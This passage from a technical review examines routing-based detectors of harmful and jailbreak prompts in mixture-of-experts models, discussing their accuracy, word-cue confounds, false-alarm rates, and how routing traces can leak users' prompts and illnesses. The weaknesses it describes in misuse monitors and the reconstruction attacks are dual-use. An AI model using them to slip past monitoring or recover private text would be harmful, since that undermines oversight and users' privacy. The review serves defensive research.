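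Lv and colleagues also attribute the result on PAIR to the threshold, but that can only be part of the explanation, because the detector also ranks prompts less well on PAIR. The false-positive rate is the same as for the other two methods, so the further loss of accuracy comes from missed jailbreaks, and raising the threshold would cause more of them. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.954 would limit accuracy to about 0.88, even at the best threshold.

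### A detector that uses router logits

At least one other published detector uses routing to flag harmful requests. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026, *Reading, Not Manipulating*) built it for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. A request to these models can be harmful even if the image and the question are each harmless alone.

The detector is simpler than RouteScan. At the end of prefill, it takes the router logits for the last token of the prompt at every MoE layer, standardises them, and passes them to a logistic regression. It doesn't need expert loads because attention has brought information from the image and the question into the last token's vector. In a chat model, the last token is usually the same marker for every prompt, so differences in its logits reflect the context and not the token itself.

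Yang and colleagues tested the detector on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, where it uses 6,144 logits, and Kimi-VL-A3B, where it uses 1,728. They trained it on 5,200 requests, mostly from the HoliSafe benchmark, which has separate labels for the image, the text and their combination. Because the Qwen3-VL detector uses more logits than it has training examples, it depends on a strong penalty to avoid overfitting.

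The table shows the share of harmless requests that the system refused and the share of harmful requests that it answered. Lower is better in every row.

| Type of request | Qwen3-VL alone | Qwen3-VL with detector | Kimi-VL alone | Kimi-VL with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Harmful only in combination | 50.5% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| Harmful text, harmless image | 15.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 0.5% |
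| Harmless text, harmful image | 84.5% | 14.5% | 93.0% | 13.5% |
| Harmful text and image | 15.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 33.6% | 4.4% | 67.8% | 5.4% |

The low averages depend on the mix of requests, because four of the five types are harmful. Ordinary traffic is mostly harmless, so the first row would matter most there, and in that row the detector makes both models worse. Both detectors use a threshold of 0.4, but one system refuses 5.5% of harmless requests and the other refuses 12%. On MMMU, a set of harmless exam questions with images, the detector lowered Kimi-VL's score from 43% to 37% and Qwen3-VL's from 43% to 41.5%.

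Without retraining, the detector stopped every harmful request in samples from two other benchmarks, MISHard and MM-SafetyBench. Those samples contained only harmful requests, so a detector that refused everything would have done equally well.

A harder test was to leave one type of harmful request out of the detector's training data. When the detector was trained without examples that combine harmless text with a harmful image, Qwen3-VL answered 83.4% of such requests, compared with 14.5% after full training and 84.5% with no detector. For requests whose text and image are harmful only in combination, leaving them out raised the rate from 2% to 32%. The two types with harmful text remained easy to detect even when left out. The detector probably learns several patterns of harm, and a pattern learned from harmful text is little help when the text is harmless.

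Yang and colleagues also tested which layers and experts the signal comes from. On Qwen3-VL, detectors that used only early, middle or late layers all caught most harmful requests. The early-layer detector refused 14.5% of harmless requests, the middle-layer one 9.5%, and the late-layer one 5.5%, the same as the full detector. The researchers then kept only some of the 128 experts in each layer. The system refused 8.5% of harmless requests with the eight experts that had the largest coefficients, and 10.7% on average with eight random ones. With 64 experts per layer, the figures were 5.5% and 6.2%. So no small set of experts is essential, which fits the idea that detection adds up many small differences.

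Routing data can also help detect made-up answers. InnerExpert, the detector in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), does this by combining signals from the MoE layers with signals that any transformer has. It computes 1,360 numbers per token for OLMoE. It updates these numbers as the model generates its answer, so it works at a later stage than a detector that stops requests at the end of prefill.

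### SAFEx selects experts by routing but reads their outputs

Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEX*, used routing to look for the experts that recognise harmful content. They collected direct harmful requests, jailbreak versions of the same requests, and harmless prompts. For each group X, they estimated how often each expert e is active:

p(e | X) = (tokens that activate e) / (all tokens).

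A ranking by this rate depends on which prompts happen to be in the group. They therefore drew K subsamples, took the N most active experts in each, and kept only those that appeared every time:

E_top(X) = Top_N(X₁) ∩ Top_N(X₂) ∩ … ∩ Top_N(X_K).

This is a strict filter. If the subsamples were independent, an expert with a 90% chance of making the top N in each one would pass all ten rounds only 35% of the time, while an expert with a 99% chance would pass 90% of the time.

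The "harmful content detection group" consists of the experts that pass the filter for both direct requests and jailbreaks:

E_id = E_top(direct) ∩ E_top(jailbreak).

The formula is based on the idea that an expert that recognises harmful content should be active whether or not the request is disguised. But it does not exclude experts that are also active on harmless prompts. In the charts of the most active experts in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, seven experts appear for both direct requests and jailbreaks, and three of those seven also appear for harmless prompts. The activation rates also include tokens the model generated, so they partly reflect how it answered.

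To test the group, Lai and colleagues trained a linear probe on each expert in it. They used routing to choose which experts to probe, but each probe's input is the expert's output vector, averaged over the tokens of the prompt, so this is not a routing detector. The output vector contains much more information than a record of how often the router selected the expert.

Lai and colleagues present the scores only as box plots, with axes that run from 0.7 to 0.9 or 1.0. In all three models, probes on the selected experts had higher accuracy, precision, recall and F1 than probes on five random experts from nearby positions. Part of this advantage could arise because the selected experts process more tokens in training, which may make their outputs more informative on any subject. Comparing them with experts outside the group that process a similar number of tokens would help settle this. A test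 of routing itself would need a probe that uses the experts' activation rates instead of their outputs.

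## How far can the reported accuracy be trusted?

RouteScan's scores are good evidence that routing differs between a harmful request and the same request with its harmful words replaced. They are weaker evidence that routing reveals harmful intent, because the detector may be responding to the words rather than the intent. The scores also don't show how many harmful prompts the detector would catch at a false-positive rate a provider could tolerate.

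### Harmful words or harmful intent?

A detector can separate a matched pair such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread" by recognising the word "bomb". The prompts in such a pair therefore differ in more than intent, although Lv and colleagues argue that intent is the only difference.

This would not matter if alarming words and harmful intent always went together, but they don't:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
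|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | "How to make a bomb" | "How to kill a Python process" |
| Ordinary words | "How can I read my neighbour's messages?" | "How to make a bread" |

RouteScan's matched pairs cover the top-left and bottom-right cells. A detector that responds to words and one that responds to intent would produce the same results in those cells and different results only in the other two.

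The jailbreak tests give some evidence that the detector doesn't rely only on wording, because CodeChameleon encrypts the request's wording. But the harmless prompts in those tests weren't disguised, and jailbreak templates are usually much longer than the requests they contain, so a detector that measured only length might also score well.

A detector can still rely on particular words when it is tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on, because benchmarks of harmful requests cover many of the same subjects. Words it learned from one benchmark, such as "malware" and "explosive", will also appear in the next.

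The direct way to check whether wording could explain the reported accuracy is to train a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a prompt and ignores their order. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* uses such a classifier to set a lower bound on how well prompts can be classified from wording alone.

 The classifier in that 2026 paper counts single words and adjacent word pairs, and gives rare ones more weight.

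Such baselines can score well. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a similar classifier reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection without using a language model's internal state. On sentiment, where "not bad" is positive, it reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used the internal state. These datasets differ from RouteScan's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but vocabulary alone can be enough for an AUROC above 0.9 on harmful prompts.

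Lv and colleagues don't report results for a residual-stream probe or for a text classifier trained on their own pairs. Without the text classifier's results, readers can't tell how much of RouteScan's accuracy comes from anything other than word choice.

### What probes learned from similar data

Researchers have studied this problem more closely in residual-stream probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets but much lower on prompts from other datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful dataset, detected only 15.2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 7.5% of those in HarmBench. A bag-of-words classifier nearly matched the probes when tested on the same datasets it was trained on, with accuracies from 84%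 to 100%.

The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, much as Lv and colleagues did. The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the rewrites correctly, so the probes had evidently learned to associate certain phrasings with harm.

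The probes also relied on individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

RouteScan's training data should prevent the first error because its harmless examples have the same phrasing as the harmful ones. RouteScan could still make the second error, and testing it on XSTest would show whether it does.

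In a 2026 research report, Maruyama and Pace found further evidence of the word cue by testing probes on 39 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of OLMo 3 7B. Each probe used the direction from the average internal state for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones. The AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation, before the model had learned anything useful about language.

An untrained model cannot recognise harmful intent, but its internal state still depends on the words in the prompt because it gives each token its own fixed, random vector. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories of harm. It stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy, so the rewording had not removed every superficial cue.

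On Wang, Wei and colleagues' structure-preserving rewrites, probes on the untrained model scored near chance and those on later checkpoints generally did better, which suggests that training the model adds something useful. The near-chance score also shows that keyword replacement does not help every word-based detector equally. These probes had learned their directions from other datasets, while RouteScan trains on the same kind of rewrites as it is tested on.

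The same check would take little compute for a routing detector. An untrained router also sends tokens to experts according to their vectors, so researchers could train the detector on routing from a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the detector scored nearly as well as it does with the trained model, most of the accuracy would have to come from superficial cues.

Rewording alone would be a less decisive test for a detector based on routing. Routing depends partly on a word's meaning, so "steal" and "pilfer" may activate similar experts. A detector could therefore stay accurate after the rewording even if it is still responding to alarming words.

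### Harder harmless prompts

Changing only the harmless prompts can turn a detector's good result into a bad one. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, studied a detector that needs no trained classifier. At each token, it calculates the uncertainty of a middle layer's rough prediction of the next token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the detector's score is the share of steps at which this uncertainty falls.

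The mean AUROC was 0.941 when the harmless class consisted of ordinary chat requests and other easy prompts. It was 0.348 when the harmless class consisted of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful requests. Both tests used the same model and harmful datasets.

| Model | Easier harmless prompts | JailbreakBench harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
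| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to give the harmless prompts higher scores than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that their signal reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful. They describe the result as a diagnosis rather than a failure, since most harmless prompts in ordinary use are routine requests.

That defence is partly persuasive, because a provider cares most about the traffic it receives. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measures the two kinds of false alarm separately. One harmless test set consists mainly of ordinary requests. Cybersecurity experts wrote or selected another, which includes questions such as how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach.

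The probe chosen by Kramár and colleagues flagged 0.7% of the ordinary requests and 6.71% of the expert-curated ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, flagged 0.3% and 14.09%. When setting the probe's threshold, they gave false alarms on ordinary requests 25 times the weight of those on the harder prompts, because ordinary requests are much more common than attacks.

RouteScan's harmless rewrites keep the phrasing of harmful requests, which makes them harder to classify than ordinary traffic in one respect. But they lack the alarming words that make safe questions about security or medicine hard to classify.

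### Does any of the signal generalise?

Later work on probes supports a less pessimistic view than *False Sense of Security*. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested probes on each of 18 datasets after training them on the other 17. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in a conventional test to 0.912. Across four models the drop was large, between 8.0 and 16.5 points, but the probes still performed well above chance.

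Part of the conventional score probably came from recognising datasets. A separate classifier used the model's internal features to identify which dataset a prompt came from, with 96.6% accuracy. Many of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so for those the source determined the label. However, removing the directions that best identified the source made detection slightly worse, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

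RouteScan's tests hold out whole datasets, so its AUROCs of 0.919 to 0.999 are more informative than those from a conventional test. But Fomin warns that holding out datasets underestimates how much performance drops in real use when the datasets share a methodology. The harmless prompts in all of RouteScan's datasets were made the same way, by keyword replacement.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports better generalisation. Probes trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models. The test set included HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest, none of which the probes had seen in training.

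Llorente-Saguer first had to remove the final punctuation from every prompt. The harmful prompts in AdvBench all end with a full stop, while most of the harmless instructions in Alpaca do not, so punctuation alone separated the two datasets almost perfectly.

The model may also contain information about harm that a simple probe misses. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that models classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly when asked directly whether the prompts were safe. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used this idea to improve probes. They added a short instruction to classify the prompt and read the internal state after it, which raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 points.

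Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. These results suggest that probes can learn something that carries over to new data, but not that every high score reflects it. A routing detector has less information to work with, so it needs separate evidence that it works on new data.

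### False alarms when harmful prompts are rare

Even a detector that generalises well can have a high AUROC and still be hard to use. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of harmful prompts with a false-positive rate of 5% produces 95 correct flags and 4,995 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%.

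If the false-positive rate were 0.1% and the detector still caught 95% of harmful prompts, it would raise about 100 false alarms and its precision would be about 49%.

But a provider usually cannot lower the false-positive rate without missing more harmful prompts. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector that catches 95% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-positive rate has an AUROC of 0.99. Raising its threshold has the following effect.

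| False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 100 | 37% |

Under the same assumption, small differences in AUROC can mean large differences in the share of harmful prompts caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. RouteScan's lowest AUROC on unfamiliar datasets, 0.919, would correspond to catching 36% of them, an AUROC of 0.98 to 72%, and its highest, 0.999, to 98%.

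Real scores need not follow the normal-distribution model. Llorente-Saguer tested a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters and an AUROC of 0.94. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 30% of harmful prompts, while the normal-distribution model would predict 45%. The detection rate at a low false-positive rate therefore has to be measured, but Lv and colleagues report only AUROC, accuracy and F1.

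Their test sets are also too small to measure very low false-positive rates. The standard HarmBench set has 200 harmful prompts, so one false alarm among 200 matching harmless rewrites is a rate of 0.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

A high false-positive rate is more acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic tested for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. Even if all those refusals were mistakes, there would be about 50 false alarms per 100,000 requests.

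### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test of a routing detector would start with natural traffic, because keyword-swapped rewrites and benchmark prompts cannot show how often the detector would flag ordinary users. Harmful prompts are rare enough in natural traffic that the share of requests flagged is a useful upper estimate of the false alarm rate, even without labels.

The test also needs safe prompts on sensitive topics, including questions about security, medicine, weapons and crime that contain the same alarming words as harmful requests. Scoring these prompts separately would keep the much larger number of routine requests from hiding false alarms. Harmful requests in ordinary words would test how often the detector misses harmful requests that lack those alarming words.

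The routing detector should be compared with a bag-of-words classifier trained and tested on exactly the same prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is a good example of this kind of comparison. It compares probes with classifiers that use single words, word pairs, short character sequences or only the length of the prompt. It trains them on XSTest and tests them on a separate set that includes 1,319 difficult prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. Comparing the detector with a residual-stream probe as well would show whether routing adds any information to what the residual stream already provides.

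Researchers should choose a low false-positive rate in advance, such as 0.1%, and set each detector's threshold on separate data. They should then report the share of harmful prompts each detector catches and its actual false-positive rate. If the bag-of-words classifier catches as many harmful prompts as the routing detector, a provider that can read the prompts has no reason to prefer routing for its accuracy.

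## How much of a prompt can be recovered from its routing record?

In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91.2% of the tokens in short passages from full routing traces, using only the selected experts. An expert-load vector reveals less because it discards token order, and Lv and colleagues failed to reconstruct medical prompts from hardware estimates of such vectors. Load vectors can still reveal sensitive details, including which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentions.

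This matters for detection as well as privacy, since a detector cannot use information that the record has lost.

### Reconstructing text from full traces

Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, split into 32-token passages. For each token, they recorded which 4 of the 32 experts the router selected in each of the 24 layers, but not the router's scores. They trained two neural networks to predict the tokens from these selections and tested them on 10 million other tokens.

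The simpler network uses only one token's selections to identify that token. It got 63.1% of tokens right, from a vocabulary of 201,088. The other, a transformer, uses the selections for all 32 tokens together, so it can also use patterns in language. For example, if the neighbouring tokens are probably "once upon a", the next one is probably "time". The transformer got 91.2% of tokens right.

At that accuracy, a 32-token passage contains about three wrong tokens on average, and a reader could usually still follow it. But the average may overstate how well the most sensitive parts are recovered, because it mostly reflects common words, and surnames and account numbers are rare.

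The result does not seem specific to gpt-oss-20b. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had already reconstructed answers generated by DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using a linear classifier on each token's expert selections. The classifier recovered 91.5% to 93.6% of tokens when trained on answers from the same dataset, and 67.8% to 86.3% when trained on a different one, such as financial answers instead of medical ones.

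### Why a trace has more bits than a token

One way to measure a trace is to count how many different traces are possible. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b selects one of 35,960 possible sets of four experts, which takes at most 15.1 bits to specify. For all 24 layers, the maximum is

24 × log₂(32 choose 4) ≈ 363 bits per token.

A trace would contain that much information only if every set were equally common and each layer's selection were independent of the others. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the entropy of each layer from how often each set occurred. The estimates add up to 206 bits, or about 8.6 per layer, which is equivalent to each router choosing among roughly 380 equally common sets. The 206-bit total is an upper bound because the selections in one layer help predict those in another.

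Neither number says how much the trace reveals about the token. Identifying one token out of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits. Write X for the token and R for its trace. The entropy of the trace then splits into two parts,

H(R) = I(R; X) + H(R | X),

where I(R; X) is the information that the trace gives about the token, and H(R | X) is the variation that remains once the token is known. The first part cannot exceed 17.6 bits. The rest comes from context, because the same word takes different paths through the experts in different sentences.

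High entropy therefore doesn't prove that anyone can recover the text. A router that selected experts at random would reach the full 363 bits and reveal nothing about the prompt. The evidence for leakage is the reconstruction. The context part still matters for detection, because it is the only source of information about a prompt beyond its vocabulary.

Nuriyev and Kulp tested only one model, and their main results assume that the attacker sees all 24 layers. They did not measure how accuracy changes when some layers are missing, or systematically test prompts of hundreds or thousands of tokens. The attacker also needs many texts paired with their traces, from the same model or a closely related one, which anyone can produce if the model's weights are public. Replacing some of the recorded selections with random experts made reconstruction less accurate but did not prevent it.

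### What survives in pooled counts

Pooling the selections over a whole prompt into counts per expert removes most of this information. For a 200-token prompt, each layer of gpt-oss-20b makes 800 selections, which can be divided among its 32 experts in at most (831 choose 31) ways, or about 187 bits. Over 24 layers, the maximum is about 22 bits per token, compared with 363 without pooling. For a 2,000-token prompt, it falls to about 3.5 bits per token.

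These maximums are as loose as the 363-bit one, so the real figures must be lower. But 22 bits is more than the 17.6 needed to identify a token, so counting bits cannot rule out reconstructing a short prompt, and experiments are needed to find out what an attacker can recover in practice.

Lv and colleagues ran such an experiment with the GPU measurements that RouteScan uses. They turned synthetic clinical notes into medical prompts and trained an attacker to reconstruct each prompt from its measurements. The reconstructions had a token F1 of 0.16, which measures the overlap in words with the original (1 is perfect). Any two medical prompts would share some words, and Lv and colleagues report no score for reconstructions made without the measurements.

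The attacker recovered no name, date, identifier, clinical value or condition exactly. A language model also found no paraphrased versions of these facts in the 54 reconstructions it checked. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Lv and colleagues then trained probes to infer broader attributes. On randomly chosen test prompts, the probes seemed to detect acute conditions (AUROC 0.710) and severe ones (0.765). Both AUROCs fell below 0.45 on types of medical scenario absent from the training data, so the probes had probably learned to distinguish the scenarios instead. The probe for cancer-related prompts kept an AUROC of 0.746 on unseen scenarios. When it was at least 90% confident, it was right 52% of the time, while 31% of all prompts were cancer-related. Its confident predictions therefore provide some evidence about an individual user, but only weak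 evidence.

Ding and colleagues recovered much more information from expert loads. They generated synthetic health prompts that each mention one of 116 illnesses, trained a classifier to identify the illness from the loads of 8,000 prompts, and tested it on 2,000 others. Some prompts followed a fixed template and others were free text. In the new-template test, the test prompts used different templates from the training prompts. The table shows how often the classifier identified the correct illness.

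| Prompts | Illness, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Illness, Qwen1.5-MoE | Illness, TinyMixtral | Blood type, DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, about 50 tokens | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% | 99.8% |
| New template | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% | 72.3% |
| Free text, about 50 tokens | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% | 45.7% |
| Free text, about 150 tokens | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% | 26.6% |
| Guessing | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 12.5% |

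Estimating the loads from a GPU's performance counters gave 99.8% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite with the fixed template, nearly the same as logging them in software. TinyMixtral leaked far less, probably because it has only 4 experts in each of 12 layers, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 64 in each of 26.

In free text, longer prompts made the illness easier to identify but the blood type harder to identify. A longer description of an illness probably contains more words related to it, while a blood type may appear only once among many unrelated tokens. Pooled counts therefore seem to preserve a prompt's topic better than a single detail.

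A result from an MoE model that reads DNA also fits this pattern (*CipherGenome*, 2026). A linear classifier used the number of tokens each expert received in a 1,024-token stretch to identify which of 16 groups of organisms the DNA came from, with 54.9% accuracy compared with 6.25% for guessing. Accuracy rose with sequence length. Padding the counts to hide some of the differences between experts lowered accuracy to 25.0%.

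### Reconciling the results

Nuriyev and Kulp's success is consistent with Lv and colleagues' failure because a trace is easier to decode than pooled counts. A trace has a separate entry for each token, in order, so a decoder can work on one token at a time and use the neighbouring tokens to correct mistakes. With pooled counts, the decoder would first have to work out which selections belong to the same token.

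Ding and colleagues' results are more troubling for the claim that RouteScan protects privacy, because they used pooled expert loads, as Lv and colleagues did. Their classifier nearly always identified the illness in template prompts, while Lv and colleagues' attacker never recovered the condition exactly. However, the classifier only had to choose from a list, whereas the attacker had to write out the whole prompt. Lv and colleagues did not test a classifier that picks from a list, so their failed reconstructions show only that the attacks they tried did not work.

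Ding and colleagues' template test also closely resembles RouteScan's matched pairs, since both change a key term and keep the rest of the sentence the same. If expert loads can show which of 116 illnesses a template names, they can probably also distinguish "bomb" from "bread". This makes it more plausible that RouteScan's accuracy comes largely from vocabulary.

Full traces would allow a stronger detector. Someone with only the trace could reconstruct the text, with about one token in eleven wrong if the results for short passages carried over, and run an ordinary text classifier on it. But that detector would need the information that a privacy-preserving audit is supposed to withhold, and a provider that already has the prompt would gain nothing from it.

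### Auditing without reading prompts

Giving a regulator only pooled GPU measurements, as Lv and colleagues propose, would protect users' privacy better than handing over the text. But the regulator needs labeled measurements to train the detector, and could use the same measurements to build a classifier like Ding and colleagues'. To train theirs, Ding and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts through DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which took about an hour. Users' privacy would therefore depend on rules about what the regulator may infer as well as on what the measurements leave out. The provider could instead run the detector and release only its scores, which would expose less, but the regulator would then have to trust the provider's calculation.

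The original proposal also has a trust problem, because Lv and colleagues assume the provider follows the protocol and reports its measurements honestly.

A regulator who cannot read prompts also cannot check whether a flag is correct. When harmful prompts are rare, most flags may be false alarms, and asking for the text behind each one would undo much of the privacy benefit. The regulator could instead use the flags only to estimate how common harmful requests are:

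share of harmful requests = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and the detector catches 80% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags about 1.08% of all requests, and the formula gives the correct share of harmful requests, 0.1%. If the false-positive rate were really 1.1% but the regulator still assumed 1%, the estimate would more than double, to 0.23%. Even this limited audit therefore needs a very accurate measurement of the false-positive rate on real traffic.

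The largest commercial providers do not currently offer the routing data that an outside audit would need. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed 20 ways to monitor or control AI models in use, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock. One is to log which experts each request activates, to classify what a model is being used for. Ansari found that none of the four vendors exposes this data per request, but rated the method feasible within two to three years because every MoE model already produces the data internally.

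Ansari also assessed each method against 12 combinations of an adversary's role and capability. Expert logging was partly effective against four and inadequate against four, and the other four did not apply.

Outside those four vendors, some customers can already get full traces. Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, returns the experts selected at every MoE layer for every token, including prompt tokens, on request. Operators of the open-source serving engine vLLM can switch on a similar feature, according to vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay*. Both features exist for reinforcement learning, where developers want the model to use the same experts in training as it did when it generated the text. Customers learn nothing new from the trace of their own prompt, but they risk exposing the prompt if they store or share the trace as harmless technical data. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting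 traces as carefully as the text.

Returning routing data to customers can also help an attacker who already has a text tell whether it was used to fine-tune the model. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack in *When Routing Reveals Membership*. Using only the model's outputs, their attack identified 67% to 94% of the fine-tuning texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Adding the share of tokens routed to each expert raised the detection rate by 2.8 to 10.4 percentage points across three models and three kinds of text.

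Adding noise to the routing data reduces this leak but also makes the data less accurate. In a test on OLMoE with average routing probabilities, the routing data added 8.4 points without noise. Moderate noise reduced the gain to 5.6 points, and the noisy data had a correlation of 0.92 with the original. Stronger noise reduced the gain to 1.6 points and the correlation to 0.59. Tan and colleagues did not test whether a detector of harmful prompts would still work on the noisy data.

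## How does routing compare with residual-stream probes?

Residual-stream probes have a much stronger record in misuse detection than routing detectors. Google uses them in Gemini, and Anthropic has tested them on thousands of jailbreak attempts. But no published study appears to have run a probe and a routing detector on the same harmful prompts. In the closest comparison, which concerned kinds of reasoning instead of harm, routing matched the best probe once the researchers combined router logits from nine layers.

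### What the router's scores leave out

The router logits are z = W h, where h is the residual stream after a normalisation step rescales it just before the router. A linear probe on h can therefore reproduce any linear detector on the same layer's logits. A linear detector on the logits can't reproduce most probes on h, because h has thousands of dimensions and W has only one row per expert.

With E experts, at most E − 1 independent directions in h can change the logits relative to one another. The limit is E − 1 rather than E because adding the same amount to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, so the selected experts and their weights stay the same.

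Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, give a recipe for finding these directions. They subtract the average row of W from every row, which removes the common shift, and then factor the result with a singular value decomposition:

W − (average row) = B Uᵀ.

The columns of U are perpendicular directions that span the part of h that can affect the relative logits, so the coordinates x = Uᵀh are enough to compute the routing. Labzin and colleagues found 15, 31, 61 and 63 such directions in four models with 16, 32, 62 and 64 experts respectively, the maximum in each case. Computing the routing from x alone did not change any expert selection.

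| Model | Experts per layer | Width of h | Directions that can affect routing | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 4,096 | 7 | 0.17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 2,880 | 31 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 2,048 | 127 | 6.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 7,168 | up to 896 | 12.5% |

Kimi K3's routing can depend on as many residual-stream directions as it has experts, rather than one fewer, because its router squashes each logit separately and then adds a correction, so adding the same amount to every logit can change which experts it selects. Newer models have larger pools of experts, so their routing can reflect more of the residual stream than Mixtral's, which can reflect almost none of it at any single layer.

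A small example shows three ways a difference between harmful and harmless prompts can relate to the router. Suppose h has three coordinates and the router selects one of the layer's two experts. The rows of W are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1), so the logits are h₁ + h₃ and −h₁ + h₃. Each harmful token below differs from the harmless one only in the sign of one coordinate.

| Token | h | Logits | Selected expert |
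|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 2, 1) | 2 and 0 | 1 |
| Harmful, second coordinate differs | (1, −2, 1) | 2 and 0 | 1 |
| Harmful, third coordinate differs | (1, 2, −1) | 0 and −2 | 1 |
| Harmful, first coordinate differs | (−1, 2, 1) | 0 and 2 | 2 |

A residual-stream probe can detect all three harmful tokens. Only the first coordinate changes which expert runs, so a detector that has only the selections can't detect harmfulness that affects just the second or third. If harmfulness affects only the third, both logits fall by 2, which a detector with the raw logits can detect. If it affects only the second, it doesn't change any routing record.

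Even along that coordinate, a small difference may not change which experts are selected. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selection stays the same if every logit changes by less than half the gap between the logits of the last expert selected and the first one left out. For the harmless token the gap is 2, so logit changes below 1 don't affect its routing trace. The same change in h could switch experts for another token close to the boundary.

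The share of directions doesn't measure how much of a real harm signal routing loses, because the coordinates of h are correlated. If harmful prompts in the example usually changed the first coordinate along with the second, routing would change too. Labzin and colleagues also kept only the directions along which the residual stream varies most, equal in number to the router's own. A decoder recovered 67% of the selected experts from these directions in OLMoE and about 40% in Phi-tiny-MoE, compared with about 99% from the router's own directions. Much of the stream's variation therefore has little effect on routing.

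However, the part of the residual stream that affects routing may be unusually meaningful. When Ye and colleagues grouped tokens by that part alone, the groups were more consistent in meaning than groups based on the full vector. If harmfulness depends more on meaning than on spelling or position, the loss could be smaller than the table suggests.

### Where routing could have an advantage

Selecting the top k experts is a nonlinear step, so expert selections can separate some classes that a linear probe on the residual stream can't. For example, suppose a coordinate x is near 0 for harmless tokens and either 2 or −2 for harmful ones. No single threshold on x separates the two classes. But a top-1 router with three experts whose logits are x, −x and a constant 1 selects expert 1 when x is 2, expert 2 when x is −2, and expert 3 when x is near 0. A linear classifier on the selections can then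 separate the classes perfectly by counting experts 1 and 2 as signs of harm.

This benefit can remain after averaging over a prompt. A harmful prompt with one token at x = 2 and another at x = −2 has an average x of 0, the same as a harmless prompt. Their expert-load vectors still differ, with (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the harmful prompt and (0, 0, 1) for the harmless one. A probe that used the absolute value of x, or a small neural network, would also separate them, so the advantage is only over linear probes. Nobody has shown that harmfulness takes this form in a real model.

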